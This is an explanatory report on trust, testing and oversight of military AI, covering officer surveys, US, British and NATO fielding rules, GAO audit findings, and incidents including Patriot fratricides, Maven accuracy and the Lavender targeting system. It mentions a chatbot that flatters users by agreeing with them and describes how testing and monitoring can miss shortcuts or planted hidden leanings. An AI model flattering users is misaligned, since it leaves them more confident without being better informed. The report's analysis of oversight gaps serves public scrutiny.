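Surveys ask about trust directly instead of measuring it through choices. In October 2023 Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong opponent. The scenarios randomly varied nine features, and the officers rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The largest effects included these:

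| Change in the scenario | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian casualties instead of 0 to 2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

It made no clear difference whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or which other countries had adopted it. In written comments, one officer wanted precision above 95% for strike systems without a human to hold accountable. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is". Taken literally, the second position is no better calibrated than blind faith, because no evidence could change it.

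The officers seem to have taken the exercise seriously, since 87% of their answers matched when the survey repeated a scenario. But the sample was small. Lushenko (2024) reports nearly 100 usable responses in *Trust but verify* and says the officers do not represent the US military as a whole. The 2026 article also presents the findings as evidence about AI for strategic decisions, but the scenarios described a new military technology in general terms, so an officer may have been picturing a drone rather than a system that advises commanders.

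The scenarios also told the officers how many civilians the technology would harm and how precise it would be. Nobody knows either before a system is used, so a real commander has to infer both from test reports. None of the nine features concerned how the military had tested the system or whether anyone could explain its outputs. The survey shows that officers value precision and restraint, but not whether they would recognise a system that lacked them.

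Lushenko repeated the survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at universities. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept lower accuracy, particularly when the technology contributed most to the mission. At West Point, however, slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed by a margin of 27 percentage points. The two findings use different comparisons, so young officers may be more sceptical than civilians of their own age but less sceptical than their commanders.

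### Users who stop checking language models

A participant could check the advice against the aircraft picture in seconds, but an officer using a language model often has no equivalent. To check a ten-page intelligence summary, the officer may have to read all the source material, which is the work the officer wanted to avoid.

Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes a 2026 study in which researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results, and relied even on answers they knew were wrong. The researchers call this cognitive surrender. If it also happens in a military headquarters, teaching staff to recognise a model's errors will not be enough, because they may notice an error and still rely on the answer.

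Princeton researchers studying a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with its users found that conversations with it made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. An analyst who suspects that a convoy is carrying missiles and asks a chatbot about the evidence could become more certain without being better informed.

Another paper, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, argues that language models make their users think more alike. Morteza Dehghani, a co-author, worries that models discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them notice rare exceptions. Second opinions, a traditional safeguard, could also become much less useful, because two analysts who have consulted the same model are less likely to think differently.

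These studies concern users of language models in general. Soldiers may be more careful, as the West Point cadets were with aircraft, but they may also be more tired and hurried. A former senior military official told Defense One that demand for new targets typically grows after about two weeks of war, when planners have worked through their prepared list. The official also suggested that the military had introduced these tools so quickly that it might not have set up ways to monitor their effect on users. Without monitoring, a headquarters would have trouble telling whether its staff had stopped checking the model's output because it was good or because they were busy.

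### Chinese military writing

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish no comparable experiments that outsiders can use, so foreign analysts study articles, patents and purchasing records. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), written for the security company Recorded Future, uses these sources to examine the PLA's use of generative AI in military intelligence. The articles it examines express high hopes for the technology, but also worries that American officers would recognise.

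In November 2023, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science listed "algorithmic black boxes" and "unexplainability" among the reliability problems of generative AI. A February 2024 article from the same academy warned that the limits of such models could have catastrophic consequences in command systems, but it also expected the models to improve intelligence greatly. An August 2024 article in *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, noted that a model is limited to the information in its training data and cannot replace fresh intelligence.

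In June 2024, researchers from the academy and two civilian universities wrote that current language models invent too much to be used directly on open-source intelligence. But in the same study they presented a model from the American company Meta that they had adapted for this purpose, and claimed that it could support command decisions. Adapting a general model may improve its performance on a particular task, but it does not make the model's workings easier to understand.

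The November 2023 paper also expressed hope that generative AI would help analysts notice their own biases. The Princeton study gives some reason for doubt, since a chatbot that tends to agree with its user is poorly suited to that job. Haver adds a danger particular to China: a model trained to follow Communist Party ideology could make intelligence analysis less objective.

Published articles show which problems Chinese military researchers know about and feel free to discuss, but they are much weaker evidence of what units do. Haver cautions that the sources do not necessarily represent official policy, and that organisations selling AI tools have reasons to exaggerate how well the tools work. Purchasing records are somewhat better evidence of practice, and they suggest that parts of the PLA have begun to buy generative AI for intelligence work. However, a purchase does not show whether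 officers use the tool or check its answers. Articles that describe weaknesses call for equal caution, because the researchers may also be asking for money to fix them.

### Commanders and officials in 2026

Some senior officers have publicly urged caution. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in May 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI in lethal operations. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that he could imagine AI choosing targets one day, but that there would first have to be confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". He did not say what evidence of reliability would be enough.

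French admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on adapting to new technology, was more concerned about the people using AI. He told Defense One that using it changes how people think, and that they must be able to criticise its output and be sure they are "not fooled by a sort of false presentation of things". This is close to the concern in the Wharton study that users may lose the habit of judging for themselves.

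Others at Special Operations Command described a modest role for AI. Its chief buyer, Melissa Johnson, said the aim was to reduce mental work on mundane tasks and to support operators' judgement without replacing it. But mundane tasks can have serious consequences. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told Congress that his troops had used AI "bots" during the Iran war to produce less classified versions of top-secret intelligence within seconds, so that drone operators could receive it. If a bot left in a detail it should have removed, the recipients might have no reason to notice.

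The political leadership has put more weight on speed and freedom of action. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that he would reject AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and he wants systems without ideological constraints on lawful military uses. President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he feared it could weaken America's lead over China. A Pentagon official, speaking anonymously to AP about Bradley's remarks, said the department was focusing on tools that help troops find targets and strike them faster.

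Both sides have a point, because rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. In the threshold c / (b + c), the cautious officers emphasise c, the harm done by acting on a false detection, and the officials emphasise b, the harm done by failing to act on a correct one. A larger b lowers the threshold but does not raise p, the chance that the system is right, which still has to be estimated from evidence about the particular system in the particular place.

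Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the public underestimates the military's caution. She told AP that commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes avoiding friendly fire, civilian deaths and wrongly identified targets. This gives them a strong reason to care whether a system works, but they may still lack a way to find out.

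### Trust and understanding

A commander may also use a system without trusting it. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) says that officers can approve technologies they distrust and calls this a serious problem. His later article acknowledges that officers may have no choice if political leaders or their superiors tell them to adopt AI. An army may therefore adopt a system widely even if surveys show that its users distrust it, so wide use isn't evidence of trust.

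Well-placed trust does not require understanding either. A crew that has checked 500 of the launcher classifier's detections in its home region can correctly rely on it there, but may still know nothing about roads. General knowledge of AI would not fill this gap. About 14% of the West Point cadets answered both questions on a difficult AI quiz correctly, compared with 0.3% of the public in 2022, but the quiz covered AI in general, not any system they might use.

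A more direct test would show operators new pictures and ask them to predict which ones the system will get wrong. The after-action experiment came close by asking people to find flaws in an AI's reasoning, but none of the experiments with officers or cadets described here did anything similar. An operator who trusted the launcher classifier and one who distrusted it would give opposite answers in a survey, and both might fail to predict that it would misclassify the launcher standing in a field.

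## What defence institutions require before fielding, and whether it is done

An officer who cannot predict when a recogniser will fail depends on what other people found out before it reached the unit. The United States has detailed public rules for what must happen before a system is fielded. Most of them require evidence that the model performs well, not that anyone understands it. The few that mention understanding are worded so loosely that a conscientious team could comply without knowing what its model had learned.

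### What "traceable" asks for

On 21 February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, includes their text. Under the "traceable" principle, relevant personnel should "possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and how to operate it, and auditors should be able to examine the data sources, design procedures and documentation.

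The team behind the launcher classifier could meet this standard. Its engineers know how networks learn, have catalogued their 1,000 training pictures, and have written a manual for operators, yet none of them knows that the program detects roads. The requirement for auditable data is more useful, provided the auditor looks at the pictures and not only the catalogue.

The words "appropriate" and "relevant" leave the rest to whoever runs the project. Some flexibility is sensible because developers and commanders need to know different things, but no team can fail the requirement until someone decides what counts as failing.

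Two of the other principles are easier to check. A "reliable" system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers examine it within those uses throughout its life. This requirement suits a radar recogniser. A language model that answers whatever a staff officer types has no such list, so the department would have to define narrower uses, such as summarising maintenance reports, and test each separately. A "governable" system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves. They can do so without inspecting its weights, provided they notice the misbehaviour.

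After the principles, the department issued a memorandum in 2021 that set six priorities, or tenets, for responsible AI, and a plan in 2022 that divided the work into 64 tasks. The reasoning behind the plan was that testing and oversight would give users confidence in AI and that confident users would adopt it faster, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The West Point cadets were more willing to follow an adviser described as extensively tested, which offers some support for this.

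These documents have modest legal force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and "not a department instruction" (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report carried by KJZZ).

### Two reviews for an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09 is binding on the department and far more specific. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve such a weapon before formal development. The first two must approve it again before fielding, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

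Before development, the officials review the design and plans to check that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that the weapon will stop or request instructions if it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. They also check that there is a plan to test it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's likely countermeasures.

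Before fielding, tests must have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A monitoring regime must also be in place to detect changes in the environment, the data or the way troops use the weapon. Monitoring would matter a great deal for the launcher classifier, because a move to a region with different roads is such a change. Someone monitoring it attentively would order new tests before anyone relied on the old score. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

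Nearly all of this is evidence of performance, but two passages go further. The directive requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A strict reading would rule out any large network, because nobody can fully explain what its weights compute, but a looser one would only require an engineer to explain how the network was trained and on what data. The directive ties the requirement to the possible consequences of an error, which allows either reading. The list of things officials must verify before fielding does not repeat the clause, and covers explainability only indirectly, through a general requirement to follow the ethical principles.

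The other passage requires training to enable operators and commanders to understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapon's autonomy. This standard is more practical, and good testing can meet much of it. A commander who knows that the classifier fails when launchers leave the roads understands an important limitation, even if no one has found the weights that cause the failure.

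The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that the department used the word "ensure" in the earlier version and calls the new wording a softer requirement. The new wording is also closer to what testing can deliver, since no number of trials can ensure that a weapon will never fail. Its weakness is that it sets no maximum failure rate. If officials would accept one unintended engagement in 1,000, for example, the 3/n rule means testers would need about 3,000 independent engagements with no unintended ones. Officials could set such numbers for particular weapons, because the directive gives the under secretary for research and engineering the job of overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

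How much of the directive applies depends on what the military does with a model. The same launcher classifier, with the same weights, could fall under three different regimes:

| Use of the classifier | Testing under the directive | Approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| It marks launchers on satellite pictures for analysts | Not required | Not required |
| It proposes launchers to a drone operator, who selects which to attack | Required | Not required |
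| It is part of a drone that selects and attacks launchers by itself | Required | Required |

The directive does not cover systems that aren't weapons, though other rules may. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior reviews because an operator chooses the target. This exemption is reasonable if the operator can catch the classifier's mistakes. The West Point cadets often could, but an operator who has come to expect correct answers is less likely to catch them. Some autonomous weapons are exempt too. These include supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks and that target objects such as incoming missiles, not people.

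A modified weapon needs new approval only if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. A retrained model can get the same test score while relying on a different cue, so a project office might decide in good faith that the difference is not substantial. The directive also provides for testing after changes, but the department's director of operational testing decides which tests to run, and these may or may not expose a new shortcut.

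The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the department to limit these waivers and conduct its reviews transparently. It also points out that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

### The tests themselves

Developmental testing checks during design whether a system meets its technical requirements. Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can carry out their missions with it in realistic conditions. According to CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, the Department of Defense's instructions and manuals set out what is required, and its guidebooks describe how to do it. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing.

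The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the department's adoption of AI, divides testing into four kinds. For the launcher classifier, testers would first run the model alone on held-back pictures. They would then install it in the drone, where a different camera or a slower computer might change its results. Next they would watch operators work with it, and finally a unit would use the whole system in a realistic exercise. All four measure performance. The third could come closest to measuring understanding if testers asked operators to predict which pictures the classifier would get wrong.

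The most detailed public rules for the later stage are in the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). The manual reflects much of what researchers have learned about trained models. It states that these systems take their logic from patterns in training data, that operating conditions can affect their performance in ways that are hard to foresee, and that repeated training on the same data can produce different models, as D'Amour and colleagues found.

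The manual's best safeguard is a separate set of test data that the developers never see. The pictures in it must not overlap with those used in development, and they must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data. Such a set might well have exposed the launcher classifier's flaw, but much depends on how testers report the results. Suppose 270 of 300 test pictures resemble the home region, where the classifier scores 95%, and 30 come from a region where roads don't help it identify launchers and it scores 50%. The overall score would be about 90.5%, which looks like a small decline. The problem becomes obvious only if the testers report the score for those 30 pictures separately.

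Under the manual, testing the complete system, with the model installed, "must include" a list of activities, among them examining how people work with it and what its errors could lead to. Testing the model by itself "may include" another list, which covers its behaviour during training and its resistance to attack. This wording weakens the manual, because a busy team could comply while doing little to test the model by itself. The priority is reasonable in that troops fight with complete systems, but a fault like the reliance on roads is much cheaper to find with a folder of pictures than with a drone in an exercise.

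The manual includes interpretability, which it describes as "the degree to which decisions made by the model can be interpreted by humans". Evaluating it is meant to help determine whether a system is effective and suitable. This is the clearest call for understanding in the American rules. But the passage groups interpretability with system safety and security in a single item and sets no minimum level, so a model that nobody can interpret would not automatically fail.

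The manual also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. These have since become the most important systems to the department. According to the manual, updates will follow when test procedures for them mature, and in December 2024 those procedures were still immature. As a result, the two documents written with trained models most in mind do not cover a language model that helps a headquarters write plans. It is not a weapon, so it falls outside Directive 3000.09, and it is generative, so it falls outside the manual. The ethical principles still cover it, and the department's general rules for testing software may too.

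### The 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy, a memorandum to senior leaders intended to make the armed forces "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). Seven projects are meant to set the pace. One, GenAI.mil, gives about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Another, Agent Network, develops agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

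Hegseth told the AI office to arrange with suppliers for the newest models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion in buying models. He also named testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and may waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

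Thirty days is enough for some useful testing. If an expert needs ten minutes to check one answer from a language model, checking 300 answers takes 50 hours, a little over a week for one person. Finding no errors would put the error rate for that kind of question below 1%. Putting it below 0.1% would take 3,000 answers, which three people could check in about four weeks. A well-staffed team with its questions prepared could therefore reach definite conclusions about a few uses. It could not find out in a month how officers' habits change after half a year with a model, and it would have to repeat the tests for each new version. Experts may also be hard to find. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that some federal officials had difficulty getting AI specialists even to evaluate contractors' proposals.

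The board cannot waive the operational testing that federal law requires for major weapons programmes. Manual 5000.101 and Directive 3000.09 are department policy, however, so the board can apparently waive much of what they add for AI. Hegseth did not explain in the memorandum how this authority fits with the existing rules, under which the director of operational testing approves exceptions to the manual and the deputy secretary approves waivers of the weapon reviews. Waiving duplicate paperwork would do little harm, but the board could also waive testing on unseen data, which is the part of the process most likely to reveal a shortcut.

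The board can waive only non-statutory rules, so it also matters whether Congress writes a test into law. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, describes provisions in the House and Senate committee versions of the defence authorisation act for 2026. These provisions directed the department to integrate commercial AI, but also to develop governance frameworks and set up teams to manage, oversee and assess models.

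The argument for speed is a serious one. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026), from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, argues that the department has historically failed at adopting technology rather than at inventing it, and that the strategy targets the obstacles that kept AI from spreading. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he describes barriers in testing and contracting as operational risks rather than bureaucratic inconveniences.

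Delaying a new model can cause errors. If staff ask a language model 10,000 questions a day, and the old version gets 5% wrong and the new one 3%, waiting 30 days for the new version would mean about 6,000 extra wrong answers. But somebody has to measure those average error rates before knowing that the new version is better, and the calculation counts all errors equally. A model that is better at summarising reports but worse at recognising a protected hospital might make fewer errors and cause more deaths. The case for speed is therefore strongest where errors do little harm and are easy to see, as in drafting routine documents, and weakest in the kill chain. The memorandum applies the same general preference for speed to both.

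It also makes future funding depend mainly on measures of how much people use a system and how much the system affects the mission. Effects on a mission are worth measuring, if evaluators can separate them from everything else that happened. Use is a poor measure of success, because people in the Wharton study relied even on answers they knew were wrong, so a fluent but unreliable assistant could still be used heavily. Hegseth also wants feedback from operators within days. That would catch a tool that crashes or wastes their time, but it would be much less likely to catch a mistaken target that nobody can inspect afterwards.

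The strategy's version of "responsible AI" has little to do with understanding models. The department must avoid models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose suppliers' usage policies restrict lawful military applications. Hegseth gave the AI office 90 days to produce benchmarks for a model's objectivity. A benchmark can only sample a model's answers, and the auditing experiments with planted behaviours suggest it could easily miss a hidden leaning. Hegseth also ordered that contracts for AI services include the words "any lawful use", which became part of the later dispute with Anthropic.

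Agent Network is the hardest of the seven projects to fit into the existing rules. Its agents are likely to use generative models, which the test manual excludes, and the assumptions behind established tests hold less well for agents. An agent that drafts a campaign plan is a decision-support system. If an agent were connected to weapons and could select and engage targets without an operator, Directive 3000.09 would apply in full. Many arrangements fall between these two, with an agent narrowing the options and a person approving one, and for those the rules depend heavily on the person. Projects had six months from the date of the memorandum to show users a first demonstration, which is a short time to develop test methods that researchers describe as immature.

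### Britain, NATO and the European Union

British policy addresses understanding more directly. One of the five ethical principles for AI that the Ministry of Defence published in 2022 is called "understanding". Under it, the relevant people should appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers should build in the means for them to do so. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, turned the principles into duties and made named senior officers in each part of defence responsible for them.

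The British principle explicitly covers outputs, whereas the American "traceable" principle concentrates on technology, development and methods. A British team with the launcher classifier would therefore have to consider what an operator can understand about a single detection, and good training records would not be enough. But "appropriately", like "appropriate" in the American principle, leaves open how much understanding is required. A caption citing a long tube on a heavy chassis might satisfy a reviewer who did not check whether the classifier used either feature.

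NATO adopted six principles in 2021, including one on "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent. The principle allows for checking by the alliance or by individual members. Members buy and field most of the alliance's weapons, so it takes effect mainly through national testing. In a revised 2024 strategy, the allies called for a shared network of testing facilities, which could spare smaller members from building their own. Members would still need to check that shared results applied to their own conditions, since a recognition system that passes tests in Norwegian snow may fail on Greek islands.

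The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so European forces have no equivalent of its requirements for high-risk civilian AI. In 2025 the European Defence Agency published a paper on trustworthy AI in defence, but the paper is advisory and does not require governments to test anything.

These bodies ask for an "appropriate" degree of understanding, so the outcome depends on who decides what is appropriate and whether they have the time and skill to check. None of the bodies requires that people be able to say what a large model has learned. Given the state of interpretability research, such a rule would effectively ban the models they want to buy.

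### Fewer people to check

The shortage of testing capacity for AI predates the 2026 strategy. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. It recommended that the service put a senior leader in charge of creating one. The department has since issued the operational test manual and the developmental guidebook, which fill part of that gap on paper.

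The department then cut the staff available to carry out the rules. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational testing to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to stop using contractors. Congress had created the office in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would judge whether new weapons work. Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions in the office and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The services run most of the tests themselves, so a smaller central office need not mean fewer tests.

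Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, objected that the reduced office might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly. His worry is well founded for AI in particular. Under the directive and the manual, the director oversees test standards for autonomous weapons, approves test plans for the largest programmes and decides when a change to a system calls for new tests. Models that change every few months require more of these decisions, and the office now has half as many staff to handle them. But the cuts are only indirect evidence that AI testing has become worse. Direct evidence would come from comparing test plans and results from before and after the cuts.

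The AI office also lost staff and standing. MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget* reports that it eliminated its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million for 2024. An official said the effect on the mission was minimal because the other directorates had strong technical staff. In August 2025 the department moved the office from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. In November 2026 its name changed to the Super Intelligence Office, but its programmes stayed the same, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

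This move put several jobs under one official, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He supervises the office that accelerates AI, set up the board that removes barriers to it, oversees developmental testing, and takes part in approving autonomous weapons before development. One person with all these powers can settle disputes quickly, which is presumably why they were combined. But a tester who thinks a project needs three more months may be arguing with a superior whose performance depends on delivering it. The director of operational testing is outside this chain of command, so the cuts to the director's office matter more.

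### What the auditors found in October 2026

GAO published its review on 14 October 2026. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, and the auditors surveyed officials from ten parts of the department about one selected project each. The projects included tools to identify targets automatically, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. Most of the officials had at least begun to apply the responsible-AI tenets, but KJZZ also reports three less favourable results. The last column of the table below gives the 95% confidence interval that each answer would imply for all the department's projects if the ten had been a random sample.

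| Answer | Officials out of ten | Implied range for all projects |
|---|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 | 12% to 74% |
| The official did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment | 3 | 7% to 65% |

The auditors did not select the projects at random, and the ranges would be too wide to be of much use even if they had. Nobody can conclude that 40% of the Pentagon's AI projects depart from its tenets. The answers are also officials' descriptions of their own projects, not results from testing the systems. They do establish that some projects have these problems, including projects whose officials knew that auditors would read their replies.

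The six teams that identified risks of using their systems in the field did part of their job. The other four may have had safe systems, or may not have looked for risks, so the count alone doesn't show which systems were safer. It would be more useful to know what the risks were and what the six teams did about them.

The three "don't know" answers about monitoring are more worrying, though Czyz noted that some projects were at an early stage, when nobody may have decided yet. Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime for an autonomous weapon before fielding. It sets no such requirement for a decision-support tool, which could enter use before anyone has decided whether to monitor it.

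Later testing may not correct the misaligned requirements in the four projects, because testers check a system against its requirements. If nobody required the launcher classifier to work away from roads, it can pass every test in its contract even if it fails there.

GAO's findings about the department's central oversight are better supported, because they come from records and staffing lists rather than a sample of ten. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were incomplete in April 2026. The responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

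The division also runs a council where different parts of the department can compare problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because staff had other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. The council still had no charter defining members' roles or how often it meets. GAO warned that without one, the council could stop meeting again, leaving the department slow to resolve issues such as differing interpretations of the guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

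The council and the small policy division matter because knowledge about trained models is scattered. If an Army team discovered that its recogniser relied on roads, an Air Force team using pictures from the same source would need to know. Six of the ten officials said that sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the tenets. Neither body tests models, however, so filling the posts would not by itself reveal what any classifier had learned.

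The department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, which were to write a charter for the council and to deal with the division's staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed. The officials had said earlier that they probably would not hire, which is a stronger reason to doubt that the department will deal with the staffing. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations, including one to define which organisations are responsible for which AI activities.

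Some members of Congress had already raised the same concern. Don Bacon, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said at a hearing in May 2025 that the department had plenty of senior officials but was often unclear about who was responsible for what. In September 2026 Reed and two other Democratic senators wrote that the department might be adopting AI faster than it could govern it. With three of its ten posts filled, the division had one person for every 126 reported uses of AI, and filling all ten would change that to one for every 38.

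## What deployed systems and incidents have shown

Rules and staffing figures show what a military is supposed to know about its systems, whereas accidents and near misses show what people believed about a system when they relied on it. For each case, this section covers what went wrong, what the users knew about the system, whether opacity caused the error or only hid it, and how good the evidence is. The oldest case involves no machine learning, which helps separate the problems of trained models from those of any complicated weapon.

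### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classes as threats. In 2003 it used conventional classification software, with rules that engineers had written and could read. On 23 March, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. Ten days later another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

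The British board of inquiry into the first loss found that the software had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rule for identifying such missiles was broad because it had to cover missiles from many countries, and the board thought it should have been tighter for a war against Iraq. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder did not respond. The battery had no link to the wider network, which might have corrected the mistake, and the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and neglected false alarms.

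In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot ran largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in the war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have reported about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong nearly half the time.

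The crews did not know how the rule was likely to go wrong when many friendly aircraft were flying, even though nothing about the model was opaque. The evidence is unusually good because two official bodies examined the losses and published their conclusions.

### Recognisers in unfamiliar conditions

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program for recognising missiles. It was trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

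An image recogniser's confidence usually comes from rescaling its final scores so that they add up to one. Training raises the correct label's score on the training pictures, but nothing in that process makes the scores fall when a picture is unlike any of them. Confidence can therefore stay high on unfamiliar pictures, when an operator most needs a warning.

An operator who believed the 90% figure would act even if a false strike were almost nine times as bad as a missed launcher, while one who knew about the 25% should act only if a false strike did less than a third as much harm as a miss. Both limits follow from acting only when the probability that the target is real exceeds c / (b + c), where c is the harm of a false strike and b is the harm of a miss.

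This error stayed hidden because nobody could tell from the weights that the program depended on the viewing angle. Changing the sensor exposed the error without anyone having to read the weights. This account comes from one general's remarks, with no published data or sample size, although he had little reason to make his own service's program look bad.

Project Maven's users had better warning. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, repeats Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, and Air Force Times carried the same article:

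| | Objects identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Human analysts | 84% |
| Maven overall | about 60% |
| Maven in bad weather or poor visibility | below 30% |

Maven's overall score of 60% depends on the weather in the test pictures. If a fifth of them came from bad conditions, in which Maven scored 30%, its score in good conditions would have to be 67.5%. A unit that had bad weather on half the days of a winter would then get about 49% from the same software. Terrain and the enemy's habits also affect performance. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

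The accuracy figures also don't distinguish between overlooking a tank and mistaking a tractor for one, though only the second error puts a farmer in danger. Still, someone in the department had compared the program with people and tested it in bad weather, and the Patriot crews lacked that kind of knowledge. With those figures, a sensible commander would use Maven to search large areas quickly and have analysts check what it found. The figures are weak evidence of how well the version in use two years later performed.

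The figures also came from tests, and results from combat are scarcer. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, describes American strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2–3 February 2024. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. This was the first time the US military had publicly connected the software to particular strikes. The Iraqi government said the strikes had hit civilian sites as well as its security forces. Outsiders do not know which targets the algorithms proposed or what analysts did with the proposals, so they cannot tell whether the software contributed to any of this harm.

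### Lavender

The best-known allegations about AI in targeting concern Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham described it in an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched that profile. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

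The officers said that early in the war the army checked a random sample of several hundred of these people, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and approved its widespread use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

If the sample was 300 people and 30 of them had been wrongly marked, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 of 37,000 people. But that estimate applies only while the system stayed the same, and Abraham's sources said the number of people marked depended on where the army set the cut-off score. Lowering the cut-off would normally add weaker matches and raise the error rate, so the 90% accuracy figure might not have applied to the longer list.

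Lavender's reported errors are easy to understand. It sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, whose communications resembled those of militants, or people who had been given a militant's old phone. One source said the training data had labelled some civil defence workers as militants. A model trained on those labels would learn to select such people, and a test that used the same labels would count the selections as correct.

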